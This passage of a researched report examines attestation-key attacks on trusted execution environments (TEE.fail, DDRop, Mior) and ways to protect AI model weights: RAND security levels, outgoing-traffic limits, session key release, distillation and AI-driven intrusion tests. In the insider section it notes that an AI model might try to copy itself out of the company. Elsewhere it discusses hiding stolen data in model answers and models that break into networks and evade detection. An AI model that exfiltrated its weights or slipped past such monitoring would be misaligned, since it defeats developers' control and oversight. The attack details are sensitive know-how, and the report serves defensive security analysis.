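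The developer would still have 10,000 long-lived device secrets in every case. Using a new key for every connection reduces what a thief can do with a stolen session key, but someone who steals a device secret can certify unlimited new keys.

### Copying Intel's key from the memory bus

An attestation key is useful only if the owner of the machine can't copy it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the owner of an Intel server can copy its key. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the data passing through. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 by using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools.

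The data Chuang and colleagues recorded was encrypted, but Intel's server processors always encrypt the same value at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. They used these repetitions to work out the one-time secret inside a signature. As with Ed25519, anyone who knows that secret can calculate the long-term signing key.

They needed to observe only one signature. A rule that each key may sign once would therefore not have stopped them from copying it.

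The attackers obtained the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which Intel certifies and which is used to certify the keys that sign reports. They could create their own attestation key, certify it with the PCK and sign any report they wanted. The machine had all of Intel's security updates, so verifiers gave it the highest trust rating. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the attack took about 15 minutes and that one forged report passed verification even though its measurements were nonsense.

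The forged Intel reports also undermined NVIDIA's protection, although Chuang and colleagues didn't extract a key from an accelerator. They took a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer and presented it as their own. Two AI and data-analysis tools then passed attestation while running without protection. An AI developer that relied on the same checks could have sent its model to an unprotected computer.

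The attack only partly worked on AMD's chips. AMD's secure processor signs reports itself, while Intel's signing software keeps its key in main memory, where the interposer could observe it. On AMD's latest servers, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report recovering AMD's attestation key.

### Outside the makers' promises

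Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack also affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. The related attacks WireTap and Battering RAM had already affected the third generation, which uses an older type of memory. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its technology's protections. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix.

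Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to work even if the cloud company's software is malicious, but assumes that whoever houses the machine won't tamper with the hardware. The cloud company usually houses the machine, so the protection still depends on trusting that company. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), NVIDIA has claimed protection even against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

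Chip makers do release fixes for some attacks they call out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates for a different physical attack on its secure processor, as AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports. Changing how a processor encrypts memory is much harder. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't do this with an update to existing chips.

New chips could use encryption that gives a different result each time, as Intel's earlier technology for personal computers did. But Intel dropped that version partly because it was slow, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

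### Attacks disclosed in 2026

Shen and Qin showed that an attacker could extract the root secret of AMD's third-generation EPYC (Milan) server processors without physical access to the machine. They first used an old flaw to run their own code on the secure processor. The root secret is stored in 256 fuses. Software can't read them, but a second flaw let it burn them from 0 to 1. If burning a fuse changed the attestation key, the fuse had been 0; otherwise, it was already 1. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole secret.

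This method overwrites the chip's secret in the course of reading it, so the chip loses its original identity and the attacker has the only remaining copy of the secret. The attacker can use that copy to calculate the attestation keys for every firmware version, and AMD's certificates still cover those keys.

AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD had relied on version-based keys to protect updated servers from that flaw, but those keys don't help once someone has the root secret. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their work doesn't show that newer AMD processors have the same weakness.

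*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer board, made from $159 of parts, that can drop a processor's writes to memory. The processor then reads old data and can't detect that it is out of date. Once someone has installed the board, which takes minutes, the attacker can do the rest through software.

On Intel TDX, researchers started a virtual machine with a back door and replaced its measurement with that of a trustworthy program. Intel's own software then produced a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack didn't require the attestation key, so changing the key more often would not have prevented it. In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also turn on a debugging feature in someone else's virtual machine and read its memory, with a 50% chance of success per attempt.

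The same month, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. It redirects some of the secure processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls, so important protections never start. The server's operator can then read a customer's protected memory or forge valid reports. The attacker doesn't have to open the server, so guarding the building wouldn't prevent this.

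### Proving who looks after the machine

A developer can reduce the physical risk by accepting only servers in buildings it trusts. But an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a machine is, so someone could buy a server, extract its key at home and claim to be a cloud company.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor addresses this with an extra certificate. Each processor has a permanent identifier, and the cloud company signs a certificate for the identifiers of its own machines. The verifier compares the identifier in this certificate with the one in the chip maker's evidence. A key stolen from another machine fails this check because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. The cloud company can revoke its certificate when it sells a server.

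TEE Anchor uses the permanent identifier because security updates change the attestation keys, and the cloud company would otherwise have to issue new certificates after each update. Intel has proposed a similar system for its own processors. AMD already lets registered cloud companies use attestation keys that identify the provider.

These certificates create another long-lived secret, the cloud company's CA key. Someone who stole it could certify a server in their own basement as one of the company's. TEE Anchor also doesn't protect against an employee who installs an interposer inside the data centre.

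*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends using a host with no reason to cheat either side. A large cloud company may qualify when a small developer rents its servers. A developer that runs its own data centre doesn't qualify, at least for customers who want proof that it isn't reading their data.

### What erasure adds against physical access

Suppose a technician has 15 minutes alone with a server and copies its current attestation key. If the server creates a random key at each weekly restart, and the key's certificate expires after a week, the copy is useful for seven days at most. With today's designs, the copy could work until the next security update, and possibly longer, because verifiers often have to accept older versions while operators install the update.

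The shorter lifetime helps only if the technician can't also copy the key that certifies the replacements. Chuang and colleagues obtained that certifying key in the attack on Intel. Chip makers would therefore gain more from keeping the certifying key inside the processor, away from the memory bus, than from changing the report-signing key every hour.

If the technician leaves the interposer in place, they may be able to copy each new key as the server uses it. With an attack like DDRop, they can get a false report without copying a key, because the server itself signs what the attacker has arranged for it to sign. Erasing the keys doesn't prevent this, even if the server erases them perfectly.

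Erasing keys is more useful for protecting past data. A thief who steals a server from the data centre can't use its attestation key to read old connections if the server has already erased those connections' session keys. Random storage keys like Apple's protect the data left on the server's disks in the same way.

When a server changes hands, Sakurai suggests that the new owner reset any information that could be used to forge attestation reports before putting the machine into service. This could prevent someone from using keys copied during shipping, but only if the chip maker or the verifiers stop accepting those keys. A secret burned into the chip can't be reset, so if someone has extracted it, the owner has to replace the processor.

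## Keeping model weights secret

A developer can destroy a signing key and go on selling its model, but it needs the weights for every answer the model gives. The closest counterpart to a single-use key is a decryption key that the developer releases to one server for one session. The server can erase its copy of the key afterwards, but the developer must keep one. The weights also stay readable in the server's memory while the model runs. Plans for protecting weights therefore depend mostly on isolating the servers, limiting how much data can leave them and restricting who has access.

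### RAND's five security levels

Most of these plans build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the US research organisation RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with security and AI experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords and out-of-date software to bribery, armed break-ins and a military takeover. Defending well against one doesn't protect against the others, so a developer with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen if somebody leaves a poorly protected copy on another machine.

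RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log access to them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights only on servers and all keys in a key management system |
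| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Store the weights in a few places and let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware and use trusted execution environments |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate stored weights completely from outside networks |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

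### Plans for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the requirements, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

In the draft, every machine that can read the weights sits inside a "weight enclave", an isolated section of a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested and signed programs, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Anything too large for that limit has to leave on an encrypted disk, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

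These rules suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the case the draft is written for. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't disconnect that model. The draft also calls for chips that don't exist yet. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory isolation depends on the main processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes special hardware for weights where trusted execution environments aren't secure enough.

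Outsiders know much less about what developers do today, partly because a company can't responsibly publish every detail of its defences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing traffic. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't show that either company meets it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the task force's lead said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, a practice that RAND's second level already rules out.

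### Why a signature doesn't protect stolen weights

A thief chooses the software that runs the stolen model, and that software doesn't have to check a signature. The developer's signed manifest may even help the thief, who can compare the hashes to confirm that every file arrived intact.

Signing can still protect the weights indirectly. If an enclave runs only signed programs, an attacker who steals the program-signing key could sign a program that copies the weights, but would still need a way to install it. Single-use keys would leave no such key to steal between software releases, though they wouldn't stop an attack like the one on TanStack.

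The developer also can't revoke stolen weights as it could a signing key. RAND, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral, says that by 2024 a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once and perhaps twice.

### How long a theft takes

The 1 TB model has one advantage over a signing key, which is that it takes time to move. The table gives the minimum transfer times. It includes a version compressed to 100 GB because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy:

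| Outgoing limit | 1 TB of weights | 100 GB compressed version | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 5 GB a year | 200 years | 20 years | 0.2 seconds |

Limiting outbound data to 10 megabits a second gives the developer days to notice the theft of the full weights file, but no usable limit would delay the theft of a key.

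The middle column is the safer basis for planning. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could compress it by a factor of 16 or more, which could cut the time needed to steal it from months to days.

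At SL4, RAND suggests that all connections from a protected site combined should carry no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. The developer would enforce this limit in hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity. For a useful size of 100 GB, the limit is 5 GB a year, as in the last row, or about 160 bytes a second. A token, the piece of text a model produces at each step, averages roughly four bytes, so the whole site could send out only about 40 tokens a second. This might be enough for a small research team but not for a public chatbot.

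RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's hidden reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out a summary of the results.

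RAND also suggests limiting the total output of researchers who run their own code on the weights to less than 1% of the weights' size a year. Its own example exceeds this limit. It gives each researcher 1 GB a month and allows perhaps 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take out the 100 GB version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months.

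A thief can also hide stolen data inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends letting the server send messages only in reply to incoming requests, and checking the replies for hidden data. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that such checks could sufficiently slow the theft of a whole model but can't prevent small secrets from leaking. By that conclusion, the checks would not prevent the leak of a 32-byte key.

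### A decryption key for one session

Encryption lets a developer store weights on machines it doesn't fully trust and decide which servers may read them. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves a hardware security module.
2. A server starts the model program in a trusted execution environment. The program creates a temporary key pair and asks the developer's key service for a fresh random number.
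3. The server sends back an attestation report that contains this number, a hash of the program and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the report. If everything matches, the hardware module decrypts the data key, and the service encrypts it again for the temporary public key.
5. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory, and erases both the data key and the temporary private key.
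6. When the session ends, the server clears the weights from its memory. It has to request the data key again the next time it starts.

The temporary key pair really is single-use, so a recording of the exchange is useless to someone who breaks into the server later.

A copied data key stays valuable for as long as anyone has the encrypted file it opens, whereas a copied signing key loses its value when its certificate expires or covers only one document.

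The developer could encrypt the weights with a new data key for every session. Encrypting a 1 TB model at 2 GB a second would take more than eight minutes each time. Changing keys would limit what a thief could do with one data key, but a thief who had last month's file and key could still read the weights.

Encryption can also undermine the protection that comes from the model's size. Suppose an attacker copies the encrypted file from a poorly guarded storage server over several weeks, and nobody worries much because the file is unreadable. The attacker then needs only the 32-byte data key, which can leave the protected site in a fraction of a second even under the strictest limit in the table. The developer should therefore limit traffic from the encrypted storage as well.

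### The master key and its backups

The hardware module can't erase the master key after a session, because the next server will need it. Someone who steals the master key can decrypt the data key and, if they also have the encrypted file, use it to decrypt the model. An intruder who can only send requests to the module may be able to do the same by having it decrypt the data key, without copying the master key.

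RAND describes a stricter version in which the trusted execution environment generates the encryption key itself and never releases it. This protects the copy of the weights on that server without a central key. But the developer still needs another way to deliver the weights to each new server, so it has to protect a copy somewhere else.

Erasing the master key becomes useful when the developer retires a model. If each model has its own master key, erasing that key makes every encrypted backup of the model unreadable, unless someone kept the data key. Already decrypted copies are unaffected.

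At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover a lost key. This removes a target for thieves but makes losing the key much more expensive. A publisher can replace a lost signing key in less than a second, but a developer that loses the only key to its only copy of a model has to train the model again. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4.

### Weights in memory

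The weights stay decrypted inside the chip throughout the session. If a server erases the data key in the first minute of a week-long session, an attacker who breaks into the protected memory on the second day can still copy the weights. For this reason, the SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's memory and computing cores as well as its key storage. A chip that detected tampering might erase its sensitive data.

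The program inside the protected memory also has to be trustworthy. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time, which someone could call repeatedly until they had the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data, which current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent.

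The key service decides which programs may receive the data key by comparing their hashes with an approved list. Anyone who can add a program to this list has almost as much power as someone with the master key, because they can approve a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk. That program's attestation report would be accurate, so the service would release the key as designed.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

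In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. It is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure, for example in a cloud that stays within one country. The developer signs the conditions under which a server may decrypt the weights, and a key broker checks them before it releases the key.

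The exchange closely follows the steps above, with the broker acting as the key service. If anything doesn't match, the server gets no key.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the public demonstration is much more limited. The demonstration runs the broker and the model server in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. They show that the code follows its own rules, but a developer would have to test the real hardware separately.

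The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. The broker can then refuse the customer's next request, but it can't recover weights that the customer has already copied.

The standard also depends on hardware in the customer's possession, although OPAQUE describes the standard's purpose as protecting the model from the customer. A customer who owns the server can open it and attach equipment like that used in the *TEE.fail* attack. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the attestation key. OPAQUE refers users to the research on such attacks and doesn't say it has solved the problem. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore offers more protection when a company both parties trust runs the building that houses the server.

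### Insiders and extra copies

Some employees need access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on them with limited output. At most 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

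Better software could ease the conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to read its weights. For example, a researcher could send in data and get back only the model's output. This would rule out many current tools for debugging models and studying how they work, because those tools need to read the weights.

The SL5 draft requires two people to approve critical operations and sets stricter background checks for staff with more access. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough against foreign intelligence services without government help. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but the draft doesn't yet include measures specifically for this.

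Every additional server that runs the model gives an attacker another chance to steal the weights, and the thief needs only one complete copy. If each of 1,000 servers independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be nearly 10%. With 10,000 servers it would be about 63%. By contrast, a developer can sign all its releases on a single computer.

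A separate data key for each server doesn't change this, because each server still decrypts the same weights. It does help the developer cut off a suspicious server without interrupting the others.

### Imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as training a second model on the outputs of the first so that it learns to reproduce the first model's abilities. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. RAND included distillation by outsiders among its 38 attack routes.

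On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of interactions since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation a "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

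At four bytes a token, ten billion tokens take up about 40 GB, or 4% of the 1 TB model. This data leaves through the service that customers pay for, so encrypting the weights and erasing keys have no effect on it. A strict limit on outgoing data would slow distillation, but also the service for everyone else.

A distilled copy is a different model and may be worse than the original. The Frontier Model Forum says distillation can transfer abilities with little loss of performance, but Brown and colleagues note that models distilled by outsiders, who see only the answers, usually perform much worse than the original. The copy is still useful to a competitor that would otherwise have to develop those abilities itself.

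RAND recommends watching for suspicious questions and unusual volumes of queries, and suspending the accounts responsible. The developer has to look for patterns across all its users, because an attacker can spread the questions over many accounts. Even then, a careful attacker's accounts may look much like those of ordinary customers.

A competitor could also steal the methods used to train the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to do this and says a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some methods. RAND considers such knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, computer code and people's memories. A thief who has only this knowledge still needs the data and computing power to train a model, whereas someone with the weights can use them at once.

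### What AI attackers can do

RAND based its levels on the assumption that the most capable attackers need large teams and budgets, but AI is making some of their skills much cheaper to obtain. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Tests in late 2026 support this.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger security than an earlier one that an AI model first defeated in April 2026, and the institute hadn't deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

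GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Nobody defended the network during the test, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the results are a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights than to what an ordinary customer could do. *AI Security Priorities* points out that many safeguards are part of the weights, and a thief could remove them.

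Breaking into a network is only one stage of stealing a model. At 10 megabits a second, the attacker would have to go unnoticed for another nine days to copy the full 1 TB file, and a test without defenders can't show whether an AI could do that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets.

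Limits on outgoing traffic may therefore matter more as break-ins get cheaper, because they force the attacker to stay hidden for longer.
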